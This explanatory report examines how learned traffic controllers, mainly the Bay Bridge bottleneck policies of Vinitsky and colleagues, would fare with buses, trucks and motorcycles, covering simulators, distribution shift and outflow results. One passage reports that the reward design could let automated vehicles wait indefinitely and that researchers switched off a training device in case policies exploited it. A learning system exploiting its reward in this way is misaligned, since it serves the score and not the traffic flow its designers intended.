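# Robustness of learned traffic controllers to buses, trucks and motorcycles

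## How traffic controllers are trained, and why the surrounding vehicles matter

A learned traffic controller is a program that influences road traffic using rules it learned by trial and error in a simulator, rather than rules an engineer wrote. It may control a few automated vehicles, a set of traffic lights, or electronic speed-limit signs. The usual aim is to get more vehicles per hour through a place where they would otherwise queue. Most researchers have trained these controllers among simulated human drivers in identical passenger cars. Real roads also carry buses, trucks and motorcycles, and a controller that works well among cars may work less well among them. How much less depends on what the controller learned in training and on how the surrounding vehicles contribute to traffic jams.

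### Learning by trial and error

Traffic controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, which Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025) describe for traffic lights in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*. At each step, the controller receives an observation, such as the length of the queue on each approach to the intersection, and chooses an action, here which movements get a green light. The simulator then moves the vehicles forward and returns a reward, a number that scores the result. In the signal controllers that Taschin and colleagues tested, the reward is the negative of the queue length, so shorter queues score higher. The policy is the function that turns observations into actions, and in recent work it is almost always a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time, with a reward k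 steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

One common algorithm trains the network to estimate Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that follows if the controller takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After a simulated step with reward r and new situation s′, the algorithm compares the old estimate with r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It then changes the network slightly to reduce the difference. Because s′ always comes from the simulator, the estimates depend on how the simulated traffic behaves, including how fast a queue gets moving and how closely drivers follow one another. Taschin and colleagues point out that the probability of moving from s to s′ depends on driver behaviour, arrival rates and vehicle accelerations, and that the learned Q values become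 outdated when these change. A network trained only on cars gives no indication of which estimates hold only for car traffic.

*EnduRL* (Poudel, Li and Heaslip, 2023) describes a controller that drives an automated vehicle. Its observation consists of the vehicle's own speed, the relative position and speed of the vehicle ahead, and a forecast of congestion, which a second network computes from the vehicles in a 50-metre zone ahead. Its action is an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s². At a bottleneck, the reward for the version built for efficiency is 0.75v − 2|a|, where v is the automated vehicle's speed and a its acceleration, plus corrections that depend on the forecast. Without those corrections, cruising at 10 m/s gives a reward of 7.5 per step, while braking or accelerating at 1 m/s² at that speed gives 5.5. Training therefore favours fast, smooth driving. The observation contains positions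 and speeds but no vehicle types, so a bus and a car at the same distance and speed give the controller the same input.

### How a few vehicles influence many

A driver who cannot overtake has to drive at the speed of the vehicle in front, so a single automated vehicle has some control over everyone behind it. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. Human drivers produced stop-and-go waves with no obstacle to cause them, and one automated car among 21 human-driven ones made the waves disappear. The paper also reports a test in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. Over the 1.4 kilometres behind a single automated car, the variance of speeds was half that in front of it, although oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back. Engineers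 designed both controllers by hand, so the tests are evidence that one vehicle can influence the traffic behind it, but they don't show whether training finds good ways to do so.

At a bottleneck, automated vehicles can instead hold traffic back. Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for a model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, treating the automated vehicles as traffic lights spread through the stream. If a share p of all vehicles is automated, each automated vehicle has on average 1/p − 1 human-driven vehicles behind it, which is 19 at a penetration rate of 5% and 1.5 at 40%. These vehicles have to wait until the automated vehicle moves, so at low penetration rates the controller holds and releases traffic in large groups. The length of road each group fills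 and the time it takes to clear the merge depend on the types of vehicle in it.

Fixed equipment can also regulate the inflow. A signal upstream admits a few vehicles per green phase, while lower speed limits slow traffic on its way to the merge. *Control of a lane-drop bottleneck through variable speed limits* (2013) takes the speed-limit approach, and *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) applies it with a learned policy on real signs.

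### Bottlenecks and the capacity drop

Holding vehicles back can increase the number that get through because of the capacity drop. Outflow from a merge rises with inflow until inflow passes a critical value. A queue then forms, and outflow falls below what the road was carrying shortly before. *Control of a lane-drop bottleneck through variable speed limits* puts the maximum in free flow at around 2,300 vehicles per hour per lane and the drop at roughly 10%. At those figures, a lane that receives 2,200 vehicles an hour carries them all until the first jam. It then discharges only about 2,070 an hour, so the queue grows by about 130 vehicles an hour even though demand never exceeded the original capacity. A controller that keeps inflow just below the critical value avoids this loss.

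The size of the capacity drop varies widely. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, cite reductions of 3% to 18% across sites, and of 5% to 18% at different times at one merge. *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (2021) lists observations from 2% to 25%, but also reports an urban economics study in which Anderson and Davis averaged several hundred days of data from three California bottlenecks and found no drop. The disagreement matters for learned controllers because a simulator with a large built-in drop will overstate the gains from metering on a road where the drop is small.

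The vehicles help explain the variation. Han and colleagues filmed two congested road sections in Nanjing from drones and traced the lost flow to "hesitant vehicles", which start to accelerate later than normal following behaviour would predict. In one example, two drivers were about 3.5 and 4.2 seconds late. A late start opens a gap in front of the vehicle, and once that gap has passed the bottleneck, the flow that could have filled it is lost. Car drivers typically hesitate after a disturbance, such as sudden braking ahead, but a truck can lag without one because it cannot accelerate faster. Vehicles longer than 7 metres made up less than 5% of the traffic at one of the two sites, so the data from that site mostly describe cars.

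*A Second Order Model of Capacity Drop at Expressway Lane-Drop Bottlenecks* (2025) reports an effect in the same direction, using a mathematical model of a lane closure. Lowering the acceleration step by step raised the capacity drop from 26% to 52%. Both values are above the range measured in the field, so the model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### How simulators represent drivers

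In a simulator, each human-driven vehicle follows a car-following model, a formula that sets its speed or acceleration from the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. Two such models recur in this literature. In 2000 Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, set out the Intelligent Driver Model. In its usual simplified form, the acceleration is

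dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (S/s)²], with S = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the vehicle's speed, s the actual gap to the vehicle ahead, Δv the rate at which it is closing that gap, and S the gap the driver wants. The rest are parameters:

- v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road.
- T is the time gap the driver keeps to the vehicle ahead.
- s₀ is the distance left in a standing queue.
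- a is the maximum acceleration.
- b is a comfortable rate of braking.
- δ sets how acceleration fades as the vehicle nears v₀; the usual value is 4.

On an empty road the last term in the bracket vanishes and the vehicle accelerates towards v₀. When the gap is smaller than desired, that term dominates and the vehicle brakes. Treiber and colleagues gave every vehicle the same parameters and a length of 5 metres because they wanted the simplest model that would reproduce the congestion patterns on German freeways. They added that closer numerical agreement would require different types of driver and vehicle.

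Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009) give separate driving parameters for cars and trucks in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*. A car has a desired speed of 120 km/h, a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a standing distance of 2 metres and a maximum acceleration of 1.4 m/s². A truck has values of 85 km/h, 2.0 seconds, 4 metres and 0.7 m/s². Comfortable braking is 2.0 m/s² for both. In steady traffic at 10 m/s, a car driver therefore wants a gap of 17 metres and a truck driver wants 24 metres.

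The other model is named after Stefan Krauss and is the default in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO’s Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, explain that it first calculates a safe speed, at which the follower's braking distance plus the distance it covers during its time headway does not exceed the leader's braking distance plus the gap between them. The vehicle takes the lowest of this safe speed, its own top speed, and the highest speed it can accelerate to within the time step. The model then subtracts a random amount to represent imperfect driving.

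SUMO can give every vehicle its own parameters, so nothing in the software forces a simulation to contain only cars. But according to SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes*, a vehicle whose class the user leaves unset is a passenger car. SUMO's *Vehicle Type Parameter Defaults* lists what changes when the user does set a class:

| Class | Length (m) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Braking (m/s²) | Top speed (km/h) |
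|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger car | 5 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 200 |
| Truck | 7.1 | 1.3 | 4 | 130 |
| Truck with trailer | 16.5 | 1.0 | 4 | 130 |
| Bus | 12 | 1.2 | 4 | 85 |
| Motorcycle | 2.2 | 6 | 10 | 200 |

These are properties of the vehicle. Other parameters describe the driver: the time headway (1 second by default), the strength of the random imperfection, and a personal multiplier on the speed limit. With this multiplier, about 95% of car drivers aim for 80% to 120% of the limit, so drivers vary somewhat even in an all-car simulation.

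The division is less clean on the road, where people drive trucks differently from cars. Kesting and colleagues account for this by giving trucks a longer time gap and standing distance, but SUMO's defaults keep the headway at 1 second and the standing gap at 2.5 metres for every class in the table. A researcher who adds SUMO trucks without changing the defaults gets long, sluggish vehicles that follow as closely as cars do.

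### When the traffic differs from the training traffic

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy was trained and those in which it is later used. For traffic controllers, it is useful to distinguish four kinds.

A shift in vehicle mix changes the shares of cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles, while a shift in driver behaviour changes how people drive the same vehicles. Simulated drivers accelerate and brake more gently than real ones. Poudel and colleagues found that 92% of the accelerations from an Intelligent Driver Model with added randomness were within 0.5 m/s² of zero, compared with 68% of those recorded on Interstate 24, where both acceleration and braking reached 3 m/s².

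When the penetration rate changes, so does the number of vehicles the controller commands. *DRIFT* (2026) notes that studies of mixed traffic typically choose specific rates, even though traffic changes as the rate rises. In the simulated bottleneck in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026), the largest gains came at low rates, and further gains tapered off at around 30% to 35%.

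The last kind is a shift in demand, meaning how many vehicles arrive and where they are heading. Taschin and colleagues took a signal policy trained on one traffic pattern and ran it on five test patterns. In four of them, the average journey took between 7% and 66% longer than under a policy trained for that pattern; in the fifth, the transferred policy was marginally better. The 66% increase came from a test with 30% more traffic in total.

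Robustness to one kind of shift is not evidence of robustness to another. For example, Vinitsky and colleagues report that their bottleneck policies cope with changes in penetration rate, but this does not show how the policies would handle trucks. The kinds of shift also overlap in practice. If trucks replace some of the cars while the number of vehicles per hour stays fixed, the load on the road still rises, so a test of vehicle mix can unintentionally become a test of demand.

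A policy can fail under any of these shifts in two ways. The first is what Taschin and colleagues call covariate shift, where the policy may receive observations unlike those in its training. For example, a signal policy trained only on queues of up to ten vehicles has no sound basis for its output when there are thirty. The second, concept shift, is harder to notice because the observation is familiar but what follows it has changed. Suppose the policy has learned how long a green light eight waiting vehicles need. If three of them are trucks, the count is still eight, but the queue takes longer to clear. Taschin and colleagues note that more training data, where it is obtainable, can cure covariate shift. Under concept shift, more data may only teach the policy a compromise between the green times the two queues need, unless its observations distinguish trucks from cars.

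Even so, the obvious remedy to try is training on a wider range of conditions. In randomised training, the simulator draws a new condition for each run, so a policy has to score well across the range. Related work chooses the conditions more deliberately. Pei, Borger and Kosay (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, built eight demand patterns for a grid of intersections in central Athens, then retrained their signal policies on mixtures weighted towards the worst cases. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) does much the same with eleven patterns. Both vary demand, but a researcher could vary the share of trucks in the same way.

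Taschin and colleagues also tested MetaLight, which trains on many scenarios (25 in their experiment) and then adapts to a new one in about two minutes. But its journey times were still 4% to 22% longer than a specialist policy's.

### Counting trucks as cars

Traffic engineers' older way of handling mixed traffic is to convert each vehicle into passenger-car equivalents, the number of cars that would have the same effect on the flow. Transport for London's urban values are 0.4 for a motorcycle, 2.0 for a bus and 2.3 for a heavy goods vehicle. A stream of 80 cars, 10 heavy goods vehicles, 5 buses and 5 motorcycles counts as 115 cars.

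Converting each vehicle to an equivalent number of cars works best where traffic keeps to lanes and moves in single file. A truck then takes up a longer slot in the queue, and a single number can describe roughly how much longer. Where drivers do not keep to lanes, as on many Indian roads, a motorcycle may fit into a space beside a bus that no car could have used, and so barely reduce the flow. On an open stretch, the same motorcycle may displace a car. Its equivalent therefore depends on the width of its neighbours and the gaps between them, and no fixed value stays right for long. Even in orderly traffic, the values vary with the setting. British engineers of the 1960s and 1970s counted a bicycle as half a car on rural roads and a fifth of a car at traffic lights.

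For a learned controller, the conversion also leaves out the slow starts and long gaps that the adjustment was meant to account for, because it changes only the volume of traffic. Training a policy on 115 simulated cars prepares it for heavier demand, but that training includes no truck pulling away late at a merge.

Simulating vehicles individually avoids that problem only if the simulator represents how they differ. In SUMO's standard model, a vehicle's width affects only how it is drawn, and vehicles can share a lane only if the user turns on a separate sublane model. Without it, a motorcycle occupies the full width of its lane and takes up 4.7 metres of a standing queue, compared with 7.5 metres for a car.

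## A Bay Bridge controller trained on identical cars

Just past the toll plaza of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, 15 lanes merge into 8 and then into 5. In a 2020 study, Vinitsky and colleagues built a small version of this bottleneck in SUMO, filled it with default passenger cars, and trained the automated vehicles among them to hold traffic back before the merge. They then tested the trained policies' robustness under several conditions that differed from training, which many papers on traffic control do not do, but they did not test a different mix of vehicles.

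### Earlier versions of the model

The model comes from two 2018 papers. *Lagrangian Control through Deep-RL* (Vinitsky, Parvate et al., 2018) proposed automated vehicles as an alternative to ramp meters, which regulate how fast vehicles join a highway and are expensive to maintain. With 10% of the vehicles automated, its controllers raised the outflow of a small model of the bridge. *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic* (Vinitsky, Kreidieh et al., 2018) made the bottleneck one of four standard tasks for comparing training algorithms.

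In the benchmark, one central controller divided the road into segments and raised or lowered the top speed of all the automated vehicles in each lane of each segment. The scores appear in *From sim-to-real* (Vinitsky, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the benchmark and the 2020 study. With 1,900 vehicles an hour arriving and 10% of them automated, the uncontrolled road discharged 1,023 vehicles an hour on average, and the best of four training algorithms raised this to 1,360, a gain of 33%. When human drivers could change lanes, the best algorithm raised the average from 1,135 to 1,378, a gain of 21%. These averages are rough, with standard deviations of about 190 to 320 vehicles an hour. One algorithm's score came from blocking a lane, which reduces conflicts at the merge but holds up the drivers behind the blockage. Vinitsky left open whether any of the policies would work at inflows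 outside their training.

The human drivers in the 2018 benchmark follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and those in the 2020 study follow the Krauss model. Both roads narrow from four lanes to two to one and carry only identical cars, but outflow in the benchmark began to fall at an inflow of about 1,500 vehicles an hour, while the 2020 road carried 2,300 before it jammed. The simulations may differ in other settings too, so the driver model may not explain the whole gap. The benchmark's best outflow with control is below the 2020 study's outflow *without* control, so results from either simulation are meaningful only when compared with that simulation's own baseline.

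### The road and its drivers

In the 2020 model, a long four-lane approach narrows to two lanes through two side-by-side merges, and after another long stretch those two lanes merge into one. The simulated road therefore loses three-quarters of its lanes, while the real bridge loses two-thirds. Vehicles enter at about 25 m/s, and every vehicle is SUMO's default car. The Krauss model's random imperfection makes the cars move a little differently, but they all have the same size and power.

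Vinitsky and colleagues also switched off lane changing for all vehicles. They argue that a road authority could do the same fairly cheaply by painting new lines before the merge.

To find the inflow at which the road jams without control, they raised it from 400 to 3,500 vehicles an hour in steps of 100 and ran the simulation 20 times at each step. No congestion formed below 2,300, but it was almost certain above 2,500 and cleared only if the inflow stayed low for a long time. Once jammed, the road discharged about 1,550 vehicles an hour.

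The capacity drop from 2,300 to 1,550 cuts flow by about a third, more than the 25% at the top of the measured range, so a controller has an unusually large loss to recover. A perfect controller that kept this simulated road at 2,300 would improve on the uncontrolled case by 48%, compared with 11% on a road with the same capacity and a 10% drop.

### What the automated vehicles observe and control

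Every 2.5 seconds, the policy sets an automated vehicle's acceleration to a value between −4.5 and 2.6 m/s², the limits of the default car. It controls the vehicle only on the stretch just before the first merge; elsewhere, the vehicle follows the same car-following model as its neighbours. The vehicle is meant to stop at the entrance and choose when to go. Vinitsky and colleagues scaled the network's output so that even an untrained policy would often brake hard, which made such stops more likely early in training.

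They compared three sets of observations:

- The minimal set contains the vehicle's own speed, the distance it has travelled, how long it has been standing, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap to it, and the number of vehicles in the bottleneck. It also includes the waiting time that a hand-designed controller would recommend, so that the policy can begin by imitating that controller.
- "Minimal + aggregate" adds the average speeds on three stretches of road around the merge.
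- "Radar + aggregate" keeps the vehicle count and the average speeds, but covers more of the surrounding traffic: the speed and distance of the nearest vehicle ahead and behind in every lane, with a flag for whether each one is automated.

An on-board radar can measure the neighbouring vehicles, but the count and the average speeds have to come from detectors in the road or cameras above it, so all three sets need some roadside equipment. The only information a policy receives about another vehicle is its position, its speed and whether it is automated. Each vehicle adds one to the count, whatever its size.

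### Reward and training

Every automated vehicle receives the same reward, which is the number of vehicles that have left the road since the previous decision, divided by 50 to keep the totals manageable. The researchers want to maximise this quantity, but it is hard to learn from. A vehicle that enters the merge does not affect the reward until more than 20 steps later, and by then its effect is mixed with those of the 20 to 200 other automated vehicles. Once the road has jammed, one vehicle holding back makes almost no difference, so a policy may never learn that waiting helps.

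The rewards also gave automated vehicles a reason to wait, because a vehicle stops earning once it leaves the road. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-vehicle game. If both vehicles go, they obstruct each other and each earns 1. If both wait, each earns 0. The best outcome is for one to go while the other waits, which earns each of them 2. But if a vehicle earns nothing after it leaves, the one that goes alone gets 0 and the one that waits gets 2. A vehicle can then never do better by going, and both may wait indefinitely. During training, the researchers therefore returned departing vehicles to the start of the road so that they kept earning. They switched this off for the tests, in case the policies had learned to exploit it.

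The training algorithm is TD3, short for twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient. An acceleration can take any value in a range, so TD3 can't simply compare the estimated value of every option, as it could when choosing which traffic light turns green. It therefore trains a second network, the policy, to output an acceleration directly, and adjusts it towards accelerations with higher estimated values. To make training more stable, TD3 keeps two value estimates and learns from the lower one, updates the policy less often than the estimates, and adds a little noise to the actions it evaluates.

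TD3 was designed for a single learner, but here up to 200 vehicles learn at once. They all run copies of one policy, and each treats the others as part of the traffic. As the policy changes, the stored experience becomes outdated because it records how the other vehicles used to drive. Despite this, most training runs at a penetration rate of 10% converged on a good policy. At 40%, the rewards oscillated throughout training, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the resulting policies are close to optimal.

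For each penetration rate and set of observations, the researchers first searched for good training settings, then repeated the training with 35 random seeds and kept the policy with the highest reward. The published results therefore show what this method can achieve with plenty of computing, and a single run would usually do somewhat worse. However, they chose the seed using training runs with a fixed inflow of 2,400 vehicles an hour, while the main results come from an inflow of 3,500, so they tested each policy under conditions other than those used to select it.

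### How much traffic gets through

In the tests, each policy controlled the automated vehicles for 1,000 seconds, and the researchers measured outflow over the last 500. These are the averages at an inflow of 3,500 vehicles an hour, with the gain over the uncontrolled 1,550 in brackets:

| Penetration rate | Minimal | Minimal + aggregate | Radar + aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,803 (16%) | 1,813 (17%) | 1,817 (17%) |
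| 10% | 1,829 (18%) | 1,863 (20%) | 1,888 (22%) |
| 20% | 1,811 (17%) | 1,897 (22%) | 1,980 (28%) |
| 40% | 1,878 (21%) | 1,910 (23%) | 2,034 (31%) |

The percentages here differ from the paper's, which are inconsistent. The abstract gives a gain of 20% at a 5% penetration rate and 33% at 40%, but the results section gives 15% at 5%. The best gains calculated from the outflows are 17% at 5% penetration and 31% at 40%.

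With 5% of vehicles automated, the richer observations make no visible difference. The three policies are within 14 vehicles an hour of each other, while the variation between runs is 80 or more. At 40%, the policy with radar observations is 156 vehicles an hour ahead of the minimal one, and the variation between runs is only about 45. At 5%, each automated vehicle has an average of 19 others behind it, which probably limits how much it can do with better information, because a long group follows it into the merge whatever it decides.

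Automating more vehicles improves flow, but with diminishing returns. Raising the automated share from 5% to 40%, an eightfold increase, raises the best gain from 267 to 484 vehicles an hour. The jam reduces flow by 750 vehicles an hour, so the best policies recover a little over a third of the loss at 5% automation and about two-thirds at 40%.

### Traffic lights and a hand-designed rule

The study also includes metering by traffic lights as a baseline. ALINEA, a rule that Papageorgiou, Hadj-Salem and Blosseville published in 1991, adjusts traffic lights ahead of a bottleneck according to how full the bottleneck is. In the version that Vinitsky and colleagues used, the target inflow q changes every 30 seconds:

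new q = old q + K (n_crit − n)

Here n is the average number of vehicles in the bottleneck over the last 25 seconds, n_crit is the number the engineer wants there, and K sets how strongly the rule reacts. When n exceeds n_crit, the rule lowers the inflow. Each green light lasts 4 seconds and lets two vehicles through per lane, so the cycle of red and green must last 7,200 × L / q seconds, where L is the number of lanes. For four lanes and a target of 2,400 vehicles an hour, the cycle lasts 12 seconds, 8 of them red.

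The researchers adapted the same rule to automated vehicles, which wait at the entrance for the time the formula gives. They tried 75 combinations of K, n_crit and the starting inflow. The adapted rule still performed worse than the traffic lights, because a light admits two vehicles per lane and then stops the flow, while an automated vehicle lets in the whole group following it. Operators can compensate only by setting a much lower inflow. Even when 40% of vehicles were automated, the hand-designed rule let less traffic through than the learned policies did at 5%.

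Training found a much better way to use automated vehicles than the adapted rule. But only the policy with radar and aggregate observations at 40% penetration matched ALINEA, a traffic-light method from 1991 that needs no automated vehicles. That policy also needs detectors or cameras to count the vehicles in the merge, which weakens the usual argument that automated vehicles save the cost of new signals.

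Vinitsky and colleagues therefore also trained a policy on radar observations alone, with 10% of vehicles automated. It let through about 100 fewer vehicles an hour than the version with the road measurements, but still far more than the uncontrolled road. They could not establish why it worked so well. The policy may not need the count, or may infer it from the speed of the visible vehicles, or the automated vehicles may signal to each other through their speeds and spacing.

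### Changing the penetration rate

The right moment to release a vehicle depends on how many others will follow it. Vinitsky and colleagues explain this with an imaginary bottleneck that jams whenever more than 11 vehicles enter. At a penetration rate of 10%, an automated vehicle has nine human-driven ones behind it on average, which makes a group of ten. Two groups would total 20 vehicles, so one has to wait until the other is almost through. At 20%, a group has five vehicles, so two groups can go at once. By the same arithmetic, a group at 40% averages two and a half vehicles, so four can go at once.

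A policy trained with 10% automated vehicles has learned to send one group and hold back the rest. If it does the same at 40%, it releases two or three vehicles into a hypothetical merge with room for about ten, and much of the road's capacity goes unused. A policy trained at 10% with the minimal + aggregate observations did perform significantly worse when the researchers ran it at 40%. The opposite error could do more harm. A policy that learned to send four automated vehicles at once would, at 10%, send about 40 vehicles into the same merge, and in the simulation a jam clears only after the inflow has stayed low for a long time.

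This is a case of concept shift. The policy may have seen the same number of vehicles in the merge many times in training, but a release now adds a different number than it did then.

To remedy this, the researchers drew a new penetration rate uniformly between 5% and 40% for each training run, and called the resulting policies "universal". Every universal policy did better than no control. With the minimal + aggregate observations, the universal policy let through about 100 vehicles an hour fewer than the specialist at 5%, but about 250 more at high rates. With radar + aggregate, it let through about 1,850 vehicles an hour at every rate, 19% more than the uncontrolled road. That is slightly better than the specialists in the table at 5% and about 180 vehicles an hour worse at 40%, though the two sets of figures may come from different inflows.

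The study is a poor guide to how much performance is lost in exchange for this robustness. A policy that had to cope with every rate beat a specialist by 250 vehicles an hour in the specialist's own conditions, which should not happen if the specialist is well trained. This suggests the specialist was weak, which would fit the unstable training at high penetration rates. The comparison also favored the specialists in some ways, because they were the best of 35 seeds, while the researchers made no seed search for the universal policies and gave two of the three fewer training iterations. With equal effort on both, the loss could turn out larger or smaller.

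All four test rates also lie within the 5% to 40% range the universal policies were trained on. The tests show that randomised training can cover a range of conditions the researchers anticipated, but not how the policies would perform at rates outside that range, such as 2% or 60%.

How the universal policies cope with different penetration rates matters for other kinds of shift. The researchers limited the radar's range to 140 metres, and then to 20 metres, without retraining. The universal policies lost relatively little performance, which the researchers take as a sign that these policies depend more on the road-wide measurements than on individual neighbours. A policy that releases the next group of vehicles when the number in the merge is low enough would produce a similar outflow at any penetration rate. But it would depend heavily on that count, which is less informative when some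 vehicles are long and slow to start.

### Allowing lane changes

In another test, the researchers let human drivers change lanes, although the policies had been trained without lane changing. Outflow fell sharply at low penetration rates. Metering only works if the drivers behind an automated vehicle cannot get around it. Otherwise, they quickly move into whichever lane has started to flow, and the automated vehicles can no longer limit how many enter. Outflow fell less at high penetration rates, because when the automated vehicle at the front of a queue goes, another soon takes its place.

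Allowing lane changes hardly affected the bottleneck itself, since inflow and outflow on the uncontrolled road were related in the same way with and without them. However, it removed much of the controller's influence. A researcher who checked only the uncontrolled simulation would have missed this problem.

The simulation may exaggerate the damage because, as Vinitsky and colleagues point out, vehicles in SUMO change lanes instantly, which allows more aggressive moves than real drivers could make. Retraining did not clearly solve the problem. Some preliminary runs with lane changing allowed from the start gave weak results, which they suspect may be due to the training algorithm. The 2018 benchmark suggests that the problem may be solvable, since its central controller, trained with lane changing allowed, still achieved the 21% gain at a penetration rate of 10%. That controller had information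 from the whole road and could slow the automated vehicles in all lanes together, while each automated vehicle in the 2020 work decided alone.

### No test of vehicle type

The 2020 study varies the inflow, the penetration rate, the observations, the radar range and lane changing, but not the type of vehicle. Vinitsky and colleagues say they used SUMO's default car-following model with its default parameters, and they describe no trucks, buses or motorcycles in training or testing. The chapter in Vinitsky's thesis repeats the experiments two years later with the same figures.

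The researchers set up their simulations with Flow, a library that connects SUMO to reinforcement-learning code. Flow's function for defining a vehicle type has arguments for the driving model, initial speed, number of vehicles and on-screen colour, but none for length or vehicle class. SUMO therefore falls back on its default passenger car, which made cars the easy choice. The researchers used their own modified copy of Flow, so the public code alone does not prove what they simulated, but it is consistent with their description.

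A Flow user could still make some vehicles slower, because the driving parameters include acceleration, braking, time headway, standing gap and top speed. A vehicle could pull away like a truck, and a larger standing gap would make it take up more of a queue, but it would still be 5 metres long. If a user adds a length to the driving parameters, Flow discards it without a warning and the simulation runs with 5-metre vehicles.

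Changing those parameters can also alter the traffic in ways the user did not intend. According to a comment beside the default headway of 1 second in Flow's code, "you no longer see waves" with larger values at a simulation step of 0.1 seconds. If a user gave trucks the 2-second headway from Kesting and colleagues, the stop-and-go waves might weaken or disappear, and the user would have to work out whether real trucks would have the same effect or whether it came only from the way the simulator calculates movement.

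### Bottleneck studies since 2024

More recent work has made the road and the demand more realistic. *A Multi-Agent Rollout Approach for Highway Bottleneck Decongestion in Mixed Autonomy* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a real section of the Shenhai Highway in Shanghai, where three lanes merge into two. In one scenario, 2,400 vehicles an hour arrive for 700 seconds, and six of the vehicles are automated. In another, the inflow varies randomly between 0 and 4,000 vehicles an hour over two hours, and 10% of the vehicles are automated. The automated vehicles control their acceleration over the last 1,000 metres before the bottleneck. Their reward is based on the average speed of all vehicles in that zone, with a time penalty so that they do not gain by taking longer.

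Liu and colleagues also addressed the instability in the Bay Bridge policies. They updated one automated vehicle's policy at a time, instead of all at once, and kept the others fixed. They prove that no round of updates can make the overall result worse if each vehicle finds its exact best response. Their training algorithm only approximates that response, so the proof supports the approach but doesn't guarantee the result of any particular run. With 10% of vehicles automated, the average travel time through the bottleneck fell by 9.42%. This figure can't be compared with the 22% gain in outflow on the Bay Bridge model, because it measures a different quantity on a road that loses only one lane in three.

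The surrounding vehicles are still alike in the respects that Liu and colleagues describe. All human-driven vehicles have the same maximum speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h). That is well below the top speed of any truck or bus in SUMO, so trucks added to this simulation under the same limit would differ from the cars only in length, acceleration and braking. Each automated vehicle observes its own speed, its distance to the end of the bottleneck, and the number of vehicles in each lane of each road segment, but again not their types.

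## What buses, trucks and motorcycles would change at the bottleneck

Vinitsky and colleagues tested their Bay Bridge policies only among identical cars, but a 2023 study used a mixed fleet on a road of the same shape. Its policies were trained in that mixed traffic, so the study gives some idea of what control can achieve there, but not of how a policy trained only among cars would perform. Vehicle lengths, accelerations and the conversion factors that highway engineers use allow a rough estimate of that performance.

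### A mixed fleet on the same road

*Hybrid Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels* (Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues, 2023) mainly tests whether automated vehicles can work from overhead images instead of exact measurements. One of its test roads narrows from four lanes to two to one, like the Bay Bridge model, and carries a mixed fleet. A tenth of the vehicles are automated, and the policy sets the speed of up to 15 of the automated ones at a time. The human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model with some added randomness. The reward is the number of vehicles that have recently exited the road.

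One policy received exact measurements: average positions and speeds on each stretch of road, plus the recent outflow. The other received an image of the 25 metres around each automated vehicle. These are the outflows in vehicles an hour, with the gain over the uncontrolled road in brackets:

| Inflow | No control | Exact measurements | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 1,449 | 1,529 (5.5%) | 1,498 (3.4%) |
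| 2,500 | 1,447 | 1,513 (4.6%) | 1,507 (4.1%) |

Control therefore still helped in mixed traffic, though much less than the 18% to 22% gain from the 2020 policies at the same penetration rate. The difference can't all be attributed to the trucks, because the two studies also used different driver models, training algorithms, actions and inflows, and Villarreal and colleagues trained for only 200 runs.

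The uncontrolled figures could be misread in the same way. The mixed road's outflow was the same at both inflows, so it had probably jammed by 2,300 vehicles an hour, while the all-car road of 2020 could just carry that many. But the 2018 benchmark, which also used the Intelligent Driver Model, began to lose outflow at about 1,500 vehicles an hour with only cars, so the driver model alone could account for the mixed road's earlier jam.

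An overhead image can show that a vehicle is long, but an average speed can't. The image policy still did slightly worse than the policy with exact measurements at both inflows. Villarreal and colleagues suspect this is because the images cover only the immediate surroundings, while the measurements cover the whole road.

Neither policy was trained in car-only traffic, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the mix of vehicles changes after training. The estimates below are calculated, not simulated.

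### Room in the merge

In SUMO, a vehicle in a standing queue takes up its own length plus a gap of 2.5 metres, which comes to 7.5 metres for a car and 19 metres for a truck with a semi-trailer. *Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination* (Islam, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes a realistic mix of vehicles from Interstate 24: 70% cars, 3% pickups, 15% vans, 11% semi-trailers and 1% smaller trucks. With that mix, the average vehicle needs about 9 metres of queue, or 8.7 metres if the vans are the size of a family car rather than a delivery van.

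Vinitsky and colleagues explained their policies with an imaginary merge that jams when more than 11 vehicles enter. Eleven cars fill 82.5 metres, the same space as about nine vehicles of the I-24 mix or five city buses.

A difference of two vehicles is large for this kind of controller. When Vinitsky and colleagues tuned their hand-designed rule, they tried target counts of 6, 8 and 10 vehicles in the bottleneck, and the target was one of the three settings the rule was most sensitive to. Going from cars to the I-24 mix changes the right target count by about one step of that search.

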